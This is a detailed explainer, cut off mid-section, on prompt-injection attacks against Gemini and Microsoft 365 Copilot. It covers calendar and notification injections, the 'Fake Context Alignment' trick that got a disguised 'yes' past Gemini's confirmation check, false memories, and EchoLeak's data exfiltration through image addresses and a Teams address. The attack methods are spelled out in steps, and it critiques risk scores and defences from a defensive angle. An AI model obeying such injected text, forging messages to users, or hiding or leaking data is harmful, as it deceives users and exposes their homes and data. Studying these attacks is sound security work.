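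The worm is more speculative, although it has the highest possible risk score. It would take a victim's contacts from their email, send them to the attacker's server through the browser, and then email those contacts the same instructions. The researchers had shown that data could leave through the browser, but they did not build the rest. A working worm would also have to extract many addresses reliably and succeed against enough recipients to keep spreading.

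Nassi and colleagues write that they left out a demonstration of disinformation because Rehberger had already given one in his memory post. He had Gemini summarise a document about Albert Einstein, and the summary ended by asking whether the user would like to learn more. When the user said yes, Gemini saved several falsehoods to its long-term memory, including that the user was 102 years old. In his 2026 account, Yair adds that the group's own delayed instructions had failed to make Gemini save anything to long-term memory. He suspected that Google checked that feature more strictly, but he later succeeded with a different technique.

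### How the risk scores work

Nassi and colleagues compared the scenarios by adapting ISO/SAE 21434, a standard carmakers use to assess the risk of cyberattacks on vehicles. They gave each scenario an impact score and a likelihood score, then used a table to convert the pair into a risk level.

The researchers rate financial, operational, safety and privacy damage separately on a five-level scale from negligible to critical, and the worst rating becomes the impact score. For the attack that opens a window, the financial damage is negligible and the operational damage is minor, since the owner can close it again. The safety damage is severe because a burglar could climb in. The privacy damage is critical because someone could photograph the people inside, so the overall impact is critical.

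Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks:

| Factor | Without mitigations | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3: a laptop or phone | 1: a cluster of GPUs |
| Expertise | 2: a computing graduate | 1: doctoral-level skill in AI |
| Window of opportunity | 3: any time | 3: any time |
| Knowledge | 2: the victim's email address | 0: how Google built the defences |
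| Preparation time | 3: under a day | 0: several months |
| User interaction | 2: a common request | 2: a common request |
| **Average** | **2.5** | **1.17** |

Without mitigations, the six scores add up to 15, an average of 2.5. An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and a very likely attack with a critical impact has a critical risk, so the window attack is rated critical. With mitigations, the scores add up to 7, an average of about 1.17. Averages from 0.6 up to 1.2 count as "unlikely", which lowers the attack's risk to medium.

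Before mitigations, every scenario except phishing has the same likelihood, so their ranking depends on impact alone. Phishing requires the victim to type in their details, so it scores 0 for user interaction and its average likelihood score falls to about 2.2, which is rated "likely".

These scores are the researchers' own judgements, and some are hard to defend. One of the abusive messages told the user to kill themselves, yet its impact is rated "moderate", the same as switching on a light. According to Wired, a set of shutters moved in the apartment. Opening shutters doesn't let a burglar climb in through a closed window, although the privacy score alone would keep the impact critical. The impact of disinformation is minor in the text, which should produce a medium risk, but the summary table lists the impact as negligible and the risk as low.

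The word "likely" can also mislead. The score measures how little an attacker needs, not how often anyone attempts the attack or how often it works. Nassi and colleagues report no success rates for any scenario. Their videos show that the attacks worked on Google's real products, but a reader can't tell whether the window opened on every attempt or on one in twenty.

The score for a protected assistant is even less certain, because 1.17 is just below the cut-off of 1.2. If any one factor were one point higher, the average would be 1.33, or "moderately likely". The six scenarios that the researchers lowered to medium, including the window, Zoom and both leaks, would be rated high.

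One factor may be scored too low. The score assumes that an attacker would need months of work, a GPU cluster and inside knowledge of the defences. Nassi and colleagues wrote their paper largely to refute the belief that attacks on AI products require such things. Yair later got round Google's actual defences by trial and error, without inside knowledge. The paper scores a different set of defences, so this doesn't disprove the estimate, but it makes the assumption look optimistic.

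### What the researchers recommended

The score with mitigations assumes five measures working together:

- **Context isolation** keeps one agent's context away from the others, which Google was already doing.
- **Chaining prevention** stops agents from launching each other and requires the user's confirmation when one request leads an agent to use a second tool.
- **Input and output validation** applies fixed rules, such as looking for the @ sign that calls an agent by name.
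- **Control flow integrity** stops the assistant from launching agents or apps after it has read outside data, unless the user confirms.
- **A/B testing** runs the request both with and without the outside data. If the assistant would act differently, it has to ask the user first.

Control flow integrity is the most direct defense against delayed tool invocation, provided that it applies to the rest of the conversation and not just the current turn. Rehberger had likewise recommended requiring confirmation for every sensitive tool call once untrusted data is in the context. This adds confirmations to innocent requests, because someone who checks their calendar and then asks the assistant to turn on the heating would have to approve it.

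A rule that looks for the @ sign would achieve much less. Nassi and colleagues count it as protection against the app attacks, but it would have missed their own invitations for opening Zoom and the browser, which contain no @ sign.

The researchers also suggest a countdown with a cancel button before each action, a notice after it, and a way to undo it. None of these count towards the score. They exclude the countdown because it relies on the user to stop the attack, although a confirmation also relies on the user.

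### The 73 percent

The study's best-known finding is that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk. But the paper lists four critical risks, two very high and four high, which makes 10 of 14, or 71 percent.

Nassi and colleagues probably counted Zoom twice. Their summary table has two rows for it, one for an invitation that attacked the phone app and one for an email that attacked Google Assistant. Counting both gives 11 of 15, or 73 percent. The abstract of their conference talk mentions 15 exploitations alongside the same percentage. This is an inference, as they don't explain the calculation anywhere.

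The difference is small, and the figure is still 73 percent if we leave out the scenarios that the researchers didn't demonstrate, since 8 of the remaining 11 are high or above. A larger problem is that the percentage is a share of the scenarios that three researchers chose to include, so splitting "controlling the lights" into separate scenarios for on and off would raise it. It doesn't mean that 73 percent of attacks on Gemini would cause serious harm.

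### Whether the invitation arrives

An invitation can only hijack Gemini if it gets into the calendar, and that depends on the owner's settings. According to Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*, Calendar can add invitations automatically from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the owner responds to the email. A known sender is someone in the owner's contacts or organisation, or someone the owner has interacted with before.

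Andy Wen, a senior security director at Google, told Wired that the researchers had changed the default setting. If so, a stranger's invitation might not have reached the calendar of someone who kept the default. Nassi and colleagues write that most people probably keep it, but don't say which option it is.

Other sources disagree about the default. Android Police reported in 2023 that Google was testing "only if the sender is known" as the default for some users. The scheduling company Calendly describes known senders as the default in *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026. For work accounts, a new control has let administrators restrict their users' choices since August 2026, and it is initially set to "From everyone", according to thenote.app's summary of a Google notice. The default may depend on the account.

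The stricter setting does not help against someone the owner knows. Several of the attackers Nassi and colleagues consider are close to the victim, such as a spouse or boss who wants to know where they are, or a former friend who wants to enter their home. A stranger can become a known sender by getting the victim to interact with them once. Google also warns that choosing known senders may reveal to people that they aren't in the owner's contacts, which might discourage some owners from using the setting.

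Calendar settings don't matter if the attack comes by email. The researchers opened Zoom and leaked the email subject by putting instructions in the subject line of a message. Anyone can send such a message, though Gmail's spam filter may block it. Wen's objection is fair for the attacks on the window, the boiler and the lights, because the paper describes those only with invitations.

### What Google changed

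Nassi and colleagues reported their findings, with videos, through Google's bug bounty programme on 22 February 2025. Google asked them to wait 90 days before publishing and met with them on 6 March. They presented the work in August at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. Google had fixed the specific flaws by then, according to Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025).

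Google's statement in the paper calls the techniques "theoretical", which is odd because the researchers had filmed the attacks on Google's own products. Google seems to have taken them more seriously than that, since Wen said the research had "accelerated" the rollout of new defences. Google described those defences in June in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). Nassi and colleagues note that these defences were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their attacks.

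The defences apply at different points in an attack like the one on the window. When Gemini fetches emails, files or other data, separate models called *content classifiers*, which Google trained on known attacks, check the data for malicious instructions. If they find any, they remove the affected items or block the whole response. Google was still rolling them out in June.

If the attacker's invitation title gets past the classifiers, the main model is the next defence. Google surrounds the content with reminders to do what the user asked and ignore instructions in the data, a technique it calls *security thought reinforcement*. It also trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks to make it more likely to ignore them. Google DeepMind (2025) built an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find its weaknesses.

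Google also limited what can happen if Gemini still follows an injected instruction. Gemini does not display images from outside addresses, which prevents data leaks through images, and it removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service considers suspicious. It asks the user to confirm risky actions; in June, Google gave deleting calendar events as an example. In its full statement to the researchers, Google says that confirmations now broadly cover operations on Workspace data, actions that cross from one app to another, and control of devices. These categories closely match the attacks in the study. When a defence stops an attack, Gemini shows the user a notice with a link to more information.

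Requiring the user's confirmation is probably the most important of these changes for protecting the window. The classifiers and the training lower the chance that Gemini follows the instruction in the title, but nobody outside Google knows by how much. Confirmation works even if both fail, as long as the user sees a clear question about the window and has a reason to be surprised by it. Google reports that it reran the original attacks with many variations and that the defences held, but it published no figures.

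The safeguards for web addresses cover only one way of getting data out. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed another calendar attack on Gemini, this time with the instructions in an invitation's description. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini created a new event that the attacker could see and wrote the details of private meetings into it. Android Authority explains that Gemini meanwhile gave the user a harmless reply, for example that the time slot was free.

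This leak needed only the calendar agent, without a web address or a second app. It fits the category that the 2025 study called tool misuse, for which Nassi and colleagues had only shown events being deleted and added, and had rated the privacy damage as negligible. But an added event can carry stolen data to an attacker who can read it. The instructions were also ones that any user might give Gemini, according to SecurityWeek, which makes them hard for a classifier to recognise. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

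In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that "you 'solve' and move on" from. Google now keeps its rules on confirmations, web addresses and chains of tool calls in a central policy engine, where engineers can change a setting as soon as they learn of a new attack. Updating the classifiers takes longer because Google generates variants of the attack before it retrains the classifiers. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the calendar study "really good research" and argued that blocking prompt injections as a class would require new fundamental science.

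The changes worked against the original attack. When Yair tried delayed tool invocation on Gemini again, it refused every time, and he had to use the notifications on a phone to open the window instead.

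## Notifications that hijacked Gemini's voice assistant

Yair published his second round of attacks for SafeBreach on 3 June 2026, more than six months after Google told the company it had blocked them. He wanted to find out how to get past the defences Google built after the calendar study. He replaced the calendar invitation with an ordinary text message and mainly targeted Gemini's voice assistant on Android. He reproduced most of the effects of the calendar attacks, including opening a window, and achieved some that the group had failed to achieve the first time.

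### Any app that can send a notification

The Utilities agent, which opened Zoom in the calendar attacks, can also read the owner's notifications. Google's help page *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* suggests asking "Do I have any new messages?" or "Read my messages." When the owner does, a tool sends the model the text of the waiting notifications, including any messages from strangers.

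Yair found that instructions planted in this text worked much as they had in event titles, with small changes to their format. They could arrive through WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, SMS, Instagram, Messenger or any other app that shows outsiders' messages in its notifications. He calls the attack surface "effectively infinite". The attacker doesn't have to get past the victim's calendar settings or install anything on the phone, but the victim has to ask Gemini about notifications while the message is waiting. According to The Hacker News, the attack works only on Android, because Gemini can't read notifications on iPhones or the web.

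Locking the phone might not help. According to Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked*, Gemini can read and answer messages and control most smart devices while the phone is locked, though the owner has to change several settings before it will read messages. Yair doesn't report testing a locked phone.

### Messages that nobody sent

In the simplest attack, the planted text controlled what Gemini said to the user. It could make Gemini report an error, for example, and offer a link to "refresh". Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* compares this to ClickFix, a scam in which a fake error message persuades people to run a harmful "fix".

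Yair considers forged messages more dangerous. In one demonstration, Gemini announced a fake WhatsApp message from the victim's manager asking for research documents to be put in a particular Google Drive folder. An attacker doesn't need to know the manager's name. Gemini already has the other notifications in its context when it follows the planted instruction, so the attacker can have it attribute the fake message to the first real name it finds there.

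Confirmation prompts don't help against this attack, because Gemini only speaks and the victim carries out the harmful step. The victim could open WhatsApp and find that the message doesn't exist, but may have little reason to look. According to Google's help page, Gemini summarises long messages unless the user asks for the full text, so people already expect not to hear the sender's exact words.

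Yair says attackers could target millions of people this way without researching any of them. Attackers could plausibly send that many messages, but each victim would also have to ask Gemini to read the message aloud and then believe it, and nobody has measured how often that would happen.

### Why voice makes the attack easier

Someone holding a phone can swipe down and read the notifications. Yair argues that people are therefore more likely to ask Gemini to read them aloud when they can't hold the phone, such as while driving.

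The calendar attack on the window worked only if the victim replied once more, which is much more likely in a voice conversation. When Gemini asks a question, it automatically turns the microphone back on and waits for an answer. An attacker who controls what Gemini says can make it ask a question that almost everyone answers with "yes", such as whether the user is still there.

The driver also can't check what Gemini has written. The phone shows Gemini's text on the screen and a speech system reads it aloud, but the two versions can differ. According to Kaspersky, there was a similar gap in the calendar attacks. Gemini had read all the events but showed only the first five unless the user pressed "Show more", an option the driver doesn't have.

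### The check that Yair inferred

To open the window, Yair needed Gemini to call a tool, and Google's new defences stopped his first attempts. He planted an instruction to open the window when the user said "yes" or "thanks", as in the calendar attack, and Gemini refused every time. He then varied the conversation to find out what Gemini would accept:

| What happened before the reply | What the user said | Result |
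|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction told Gemini to wait for a certain word | "Yes" or "thanks" | Refused |
| Nothing relevant | A direct request to open the window | Window opened |
| A planted instruction made Gemini ask whether to open the window | "Yes" | Window opened |

Yair concluded that before Gemini uses a powerful tool, a check compares the user's last message with Gemini's last output to determine whether the action makes sense. A direct request passes on its own. A "yes" is ambiguous without Gemini's last output, but if that output was a question about opening the window, then opening it makes sense.

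This would have stopped the original calendar attack, because nobody had mentioned a window. But Yair inferred this check from black-box testing, in which he could observe only Gemini's inputs and outputs. Google has not published the design, and Gemini would probably behave much the same whether a separate program made the comparison or Google had trained the model to make it.

In the last row of the table, the attacker raised the subject of the window, but the check still let the action through. The confirmation protected the user, who heard a clear question and could have said no. In Google's June 2025 example of a confirmation, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three it has found before asking whether to go ahead. In both cases, the protection depends on the user knowing what they are being asked.

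### One "yes", two questions

*Fake Context Alignment* is Yair's name for making the system and the user perceive different questions. The text of the conversation contains a question about the window, while the user notices only a harmless one. He found two ways to do this:

- **A language the user doesn't know.** Gemini asks about the window in Chinese, then asks in English whether that was all the user needed. The user hears both, but Yair expects most people to take the Chinese for a glitch and answer the English question.
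- **Text that Gemini doesn't read aloud.** Gemini's speech system skipped the text of clickable links. The question about the window appears on the screen as a link, while Gemini apologises aloud for an error and asks if the user is there.

Yair then combined the two by putting the Chinese question inside the link. A listener hears nothing odd, and someone who glances at the screen sees a link they can't read.

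If Yair is right about the check, all three versions pass it because it finds a question about the window followed by "yes" and counts that as agreement. The user was saying "yes" to something else, but the text of the conversation doesn't show which question they meant to answer or whether they heard both.

The underlying problem is that the model writes the request for confirmation, so an attacker who controls the model's words also controls the request's language, how it appears and what comes after it. A confirmation inside the conversation can therefore fail along with the model it is supposed to guard against.

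If the operating system asked the question instead, and read the action from the pending tool call, the model couldn't disguise that action. Yair recommends more broadly that companies track every channel between the assistant and the user, including output the user doesn't perceive.

### What the attacker could do with a "yes"

With Fake Context Alignment, Yair could again control windows, lights and a boiler through Google Home. He could also make Gemini open web addresses to locate the phone or start a download.

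Getting into Zoom took an extra step because Google had also stopped Gemini from opening any web address that its Safe Browsing service didn't classify as safe. Gemini also seemed to reject addresses with parameters, which are values added after a question mark, even on safe domains. Rejecting parameters makes it harder to send out stolen data inside an address, and Yair's list of the attacks he restored doesn't include leaking emails or events.

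The first restriction was easier to avoid. Yair says that almost any domain counts as safe once it has hosted a harmless website for a while. A website can also automatically redirect visitors to another address. Gemini approved the first address and then, without asking about the new destination, followed a redirect to a link that opened Zoom, joined a meeting and streamed the victim's video.

For the demonstration, Yair set the test phone to treat a server on his local network as safebreach.com, so the real website never redirected anyone to Zoom. The test shows that Gemini followed the redirect, but not how long a live website could redirect users like this before Google stopped classifying it as safe.

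#### False memories

Fake Context Alignment also got Gemini to save something to its long-term memory, which the group's delayed instructions had failed to do. Gemini asked, in a form the user didn't notice, whether it should remember their name as "Danny". The user answered "yes" to a separate question in English, and Gemini saved the name.

Nassi and colleagues had already listed memory poisoning among the threats, so SafeBreach isn't quite right to say that its earlier research had not identified long-term effects. Yair added a way to poison memory through a notification, after Google had strengthened its defences.

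A wrong name does little harm, but Gemini uses saved information in later conversations, so a saved sentence can work as a standing instruction. Nassi and colleagues give the example of a saved instruction to always recommend investing in a certain crowdfunding project. Yair reports saving only a false fact, so his test doesn't show how reliably Gemini would follow a saved instruction.

The memory belongs to the owner's Google account, so a message sent to a phone can affect other devices. If the owner later opens Gemini on a laptop, it loads the same saved information, including the false entry, even though it can't read phone notifications there. Yair says the same could happen on a tablet or smart speaker. Kaspersky points out that Gemini might handle company email on the other device. Both devices must use the same account, so someone with a separate work account would have some protection.

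#### Recurring tasks

Yair also got Gemini to schedule a task that would read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. The task doesn't send the messages to the attacker. But the victim might no longer have to ask about notifications, because Gemini would read any new message from the attacker that evening. Yair does not report trying this. Someone would presumably still have to be there to say "yes" before Gemini could open a window.

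Both effects can outlast the conversation in which the attack happened. Closing Gemini ends a short-term attack, but the user would still have to find and delete a false memory or a scheduled task.

### Was the forecast wrong?

Nassi and colleagues forecast that attacking a well-defended assistant would require AI expertise, a GPU cluster, inside knowledge and months of work. Yair's attacks partly test that forecast. He reports none of the first three requirements; trial and error, a foreign language and a quirk of the speech system were enough.

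He isn't a typical attacker. *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* (Jungco, 2026) identifies him as SafeBreach's security research team lead, and he had already done one study of how Gemini's agents worked. But his experience was in finding software weaknesses, and the attacks don't depend on advanced knowledge of machine learning.

The prediction about time is harder to judge. Google described its new defences on 13 June 2025, and Yair reported his bypass 65 days later. Paganini (2026), in *Fake Context Alignment*, writes that he spent months on it, while SafeBreach gives no figure. The time matters less after the first success, because anyone who learns the method can reuse it without repeating the research.

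These differences greatly affect the paper's risk scores. If an attacker still needs months but otherwise needs only a laptop, a computing graduate's skills and the victim's phone number, the six likelihood scores average 2.0 instead of 1.17. An average of 2.0 counts as "likely", which raises the risk of the window attack from medium to very high.

However, the forecast assumed that all five of the researchers' recommended measures were in place, and Google may not have deployed them all. Its published accounts don't mention A/B testing, for example.

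Even so, it isn't clear that the full set would have stopped him:

- **Context isolation** was already in place, and the planted text reached the orchestrator in an agent's ordinary output, as before.
- **Chaining prevention** limits what happens in a single step, but the window opened in a later turn.
- **Input and output validation** looked for offensive words and the @ sign. A rule against unexpected languages or hidden link text might have worked, but the researchers had not proposed one.
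- **Control flow integrity** would have stopped the attack if it had simply banned launching the Home agent at that point, but it can also let the user confirm.
- **A/B testing** should have shown that Gemini asked about the window only when the notification was present. In the version that asks the user to confirm whenever the results differ, the outcome again depends on the confirmation.

The two strongest measures can therefore both end with a question to the user. If Gemini asks that question in conversation, an attacker could try to disguise it too. The forecast was based on the assumption that attackers would need a technically sophisticated prompt to defeat the defences, with little consideration of whether they could deceive the user about what they were approving.

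Trial and error had also worked in Google DeepMind's own tests. SecurityWeek reports that when attackers adapted to the defences of Gemini 2.0, an earlier model, their success rate rose in 16 of 24 cases. Yair used a manual, less systematic version of this approach, changing one thing at a time and watching how Gemini responded.

### The fix, and what remains uncertain

Yair reported the attacks to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the notification injections and the new form of delayed tool invocation. Google made the change on its own servers, so users didn't have to update an app. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* says SafeBreach still published the details to raise awareness of the continuing risk and encourage stronger defences. The Hacker News found no evidence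 that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

If a better classifier recognises the planted text as malicious, it stops the text before it can influence what Gemini says, which protects against forged messages as well as unwanted actions. In its account, SafeBreach doesn't say whether Google also changed the check on "yes" or made Gemini read link text aloud. If Google changed neither, an attacker who found wording that the classifier missed could use the same deception again. Filtering new notifications also wouldn't remove a false memory that Gemini had already saved.

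The evidence for the attacks is Yair's description and his videos of test devices. SafeBreach says the findings prove that such attacks can be "reliably executed", but it gives no success rates. The only rate it reports is for the old technique, which Gemini refused in all of Yair's attempts, and it doesn't say how many he made. No one tested the deception on people who weren't expecting it. Some drivers might well answer "yes" after hearing a sentence in Chinese, while others might ask Gemini what it had said. SafeBreach sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in making the threat sound serious, but Google's confirmation makes it likely that the flaws were real.

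As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a way past the November fix. In July, Kaspersky described the flaws as fixed and warned that new ways around Google's defences could appear. The calendar leak that Miggo disclosed in January had already shown that Gemini was still vulnerable to other injections, though that attack didn't use notifications or a disguised question.

Users who don't want to rely on the classifier can stop Gemini from reading notifications. They can disconnect Utilities in Gemini's settings, which also removes its other phone controls, or turn off the Google app's access under "Notification read, reply & control" in Android's settings. Kaspersky instead recommends setting the "Notifications" permission for the Google and Gemini apps to "Not allowed". On Android, that permission normally controls whether an app can show its own notifications, so changing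 it may not stop Gemini from reading other apps' notifications. Kaspersky also suggests hiding message text in notifications, which should work with any assistant because the attacker's words never appear there. However, a driver can then no longer have a message read aloud from the notification.

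## Emails that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the startup Aim Security, found that one email from an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send confidential data to the attacker's server while it answered an employee's ordinary question. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, whereas Gemini opened the window only after its owner had said something like "thanks" or "yes". The Copilot attack didn't control any devices.

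Aim Labs named the attack EchoLeak. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the software flaw catalogue of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives it a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

### Getting Copilot to pick up the email

Microsoft builds Copilot into Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. Itay Ravia, who heads the lab that found the flaw, describes Copilot in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025) as a system for *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. When an employee asks a question, software searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's context. Although only employees can question Copilot, anyone can email an employee, so an outsider's message can end up in the context next to internal documents.

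But the search first has to retrieve that message from a full mailbox. Such search systems often turn each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and choose the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. An email about one subject would come up only for questions about that subject. Aim Labs therefore wrote a very long email, expecting the system to split it into chunks, and repeated the same instructions under headings about common workplace topics, such as onboarding and leave of absence. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying".

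The researchers had also considered changing random characters in each copy. A language model can still read such text, but the text's embedding may change a lot. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, less than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". They didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they settled for the headings. Ravia reports that Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but he gives no success rate.

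Accounts differ on what "zero-click" means for this attack. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scans a user's emails in the background, which suggests that delivering the email was enough. Ravia says someone had to ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, also assume an employee who uses Copilot at least occasionally. The attack was zero-click in that it required nothing beyond normal use.

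### How an image request carries data

Copilot couldn't send an email without the user's approval, so Aim Labs eventually used the web address of an image to get data out. Copilot's model writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that marks text as a heading, a link or an image. The browser or app formats the answer and requests each image from the address the model has written.

The image request sends the server the whole address, including any private data that an injected instruction has made the model add to it. This works even if there is no picture at that address. Reddy and Gujral point out that the employee would see what looked like a broken image.

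Data can also leave in less obvious forms. In a July post about its defences, Microsoft (2025) notes that an attacker can encode the data so that it no longer looks like text, or put it in the first part of the server's name. Microsoft also describes covert channels, in which an attacker who can see whether the assistant used a certain tool learns one bit of information from that. This makes it hard to be sure that an assistant cannot send data out.

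### The defences that failed

Microsoft had defences against both the injected instruction and the leak. Aim Labs got past them one by one.

The first was a set of content classifiers meant to stop injected instructions before they reached the model. Microsoft calls such an injection an *XPIA*, short for cross-prompt injection attack. Aim Labs wrote the instructions as if to the employee who received the email, without mentioning AI or Copilot. Business emails often contain requests to find a document or send figures, so this one didn't stand out. Ravia adds that there are few good collections of real injections for training classifiers.

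Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, but Microsoft's filter recognised only links with the address right after the text. Markdown also lets a writer put a label there and give the address further down, like a footnote. Aim Labs used this form to build a working attack, though the employee still had to click the link.

The researchers made the attack work without a click by replacing the link with an image, which the browser loads automatically. The filter missed the image for the same reason it had missed the link.

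The last obstacle was the *content security policy* of Copilot's web page, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many of Microsoft's own services were, and some of these fetch material from other addresses on request. Aim Labs first found a suitable address on SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. An address belonging to Microsoft Teams required no invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, and Teams fetched it from the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen data.

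Willison (2025) describes the Teams address as an open redirect, meaning one that sends the browser on to another site. By Ravia's account, Microsoft's server made the second request itself, so the browser contacted only Microsoft. The difference matters because the policy governs only what the browser does.

Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, which might have led the employee to the email. Aim Labs prevented this by writing in the email that, for compliance reasons, the "recipient" should never refer to it.

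Microsoft distinguishes *probabilistic* defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from *deterministic* ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The classifiers are probabilistic, while the link filter and the list of domains are deterministic. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible. These two failed because Microsoft had overlooked a notation and a service. Such oversights are easier to fix than a classifier's mistakes, but an attacker needs to find only one case that a fixed rule doesn't cover.

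### "LLM scope violation"

Ravia calls the central step an *LLM scope violation*. He defines this as instructions from an untrusted source making a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the attacker's email contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in the model's context, so the attacker didn't need to know what was there.

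He compares this to a program with few privileges using a more privileged one to reach files it couldn't open itself. This is the confused deputy again, with Copilot in the role of Tymshare's compiler. Ravia argues for a new term by analogy with buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Programmers had long known about these, but he thinks giving one kind its own name, stack overflows, was extremely important for developing a specific defence against it.

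Willison doesn't think the pattern is new or needs its own term. He argues that the whole problem results from models never having been able to take account of where their tokens came from. He is right about the cause, and he counts EchoLeak as another case of the lethal trifecta. But the term helps defenders look beyond suspicious wording. Aim Labs' email could pass as a normal request, but a request from outside the company that determines what happens to data inside it is a warning sign, however polite it is.

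Legitimate work can also involve an outside email directing Copilot to internal data, as when an employee asks it to answer a supplier's question using the company's price list. Ravia's definition excludes this case because the employee has consented, but software would have to work out what the employee agreed to. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told Goldman that the basic design flaw is that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He thinks a fix needs either ad hoc controls or a new design that separates the two. His company was selling such controls, so it had a commercial interest in the diagnosis.

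### Why access controls did not help

Copilot had permission to read everything it leaked. Microsoft explains in its security documentation that Copilot can open only what its user can open. Copilot therefore had the employee's own permissions, whereas Microsoft gives agents on Windows a narrower account. A successful injection can't reach data that the user can't access, and Microsoft presents this as a way of containing the damage.

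Limiting Copilot to what the employee can read protects documents that the employee can't see. But an outsider starts with no access, so gaining access to what one employee can read is still a large gain, especially if that employee is the finance director. Access controls check whether someone may open a file. In EchoLeak, Copilot opened files for a person who was allowed to see them, so the checks worked correctly. The leak happened afterwards, when the model copied the contents into the web address of an image. Microsoft also requires the user's approval for actions that could send content out, such as emailing it, but loading an image was part of displaying the answer and needed no approval.

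Accounts differ on how much data the attack could have leaked. Ravia lists everything in Copilot's context, including the whole chat history, the material Copilot had fetched and details such as the user's name. Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1* describes the same attack as one that could extract "limited data" under certain conditions. These accounts can both be correct, because the context at any moment holds far less than the whole mailbox but includes what the employee has just asked about. If an employee asks Copilot about a planned acquisition, for example, the acquisition documents will be in the context when the attacker's email enters it.

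Organisations can limit the data such an attack could expose by removing access that employees no longer need. Microsoft warns that employees who change departments often keep their old access, which Copilot then inherits. Administrators can also label sensitive files so that Copilot doesn't summarise them. According to Ravia, Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that would have stopped the attack, although a label might have protected a particular file. Microsoft advises trusting AI only with "information you could afford to expose", but few companies could safely expose their email, and working with email is one of Copilot's main uses.

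### Five months to a fix

Gruss told Goldman that his team had spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. They reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. The whole process took five months, which Gruss considered very long for such a flaw. He said part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a type of vulnerability that was new to them.

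Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May. Microsoft made it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack. Microsoft was well placed to check, since data stolen by the final method would have passed through its Teams service. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in use, not that criminals used it.

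### What the case study recommends

Reddy and Gujral recommend several layers of defence and predict which of them would have prevented a leak without a click:

| Measure | How it works | Predicted to stop the zero-click leak |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt partitioning | Tags outside text so that the model treats it as carrying no authority | No |
| Provenance gating | Answers from internal sources unless the user asks for external ones | No |
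| Output policy gate | Allows only certain formats in the model's answers | No |
| Address lists | Block links and images outside approved domains | Yes |
| Strict content security policy | Lets the browser load only from a few necessary domains | Yes |
| Signed media proxy | Fetches images only through a server that checks a signature | Yes |
| Human approval | Asks the user before external content is involved | Yes |

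Measures that control what leaves the browser plausibly do better than measures that influence the model, but the paper only predicts this. Although it mentions "our tests", its limitations section makes clear that Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments and worked only from public information.

Two of the predictions in the paper's table are also doubtful. One is that provenance gating would fail to stop EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral write elsewhere in the paper that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects, which is a form of provenance gating. The text seems more convincing than the table, because instructions that never enter Copilot's context can't affect its answers. The drawback is that Copilot would ignore a customer's email unless the employee asked for it.

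Lists of approved domains are overrated as a defense. Microsoft already had one, and the Teams address was on it. A shorter list would help only if it excluded every service that fetches content from other addresses. Reddy and Gujral recommend restricting such services separately, and a flaw disclosed the following June showed why that matters.

### SearchLeak, a year later

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which looks through a company's emails, meetings and files. The employee had to click one link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that block suspicious websites had no reason to object. The attack then proceeded in three steps:

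1. The link's address contained a search query that the attacker had written. Copilot treated the query as instructions and carried them out as soon as the page opened, as if the employee had typed them. Varonis, a data security company, calls this *parameter-to-prompt injection*.
2. Copilot searched the mailbox and began to write an answer containing an image, with an email's title in the image's address. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such output into harmless plain text, but it ran only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived and requested the image straight away.
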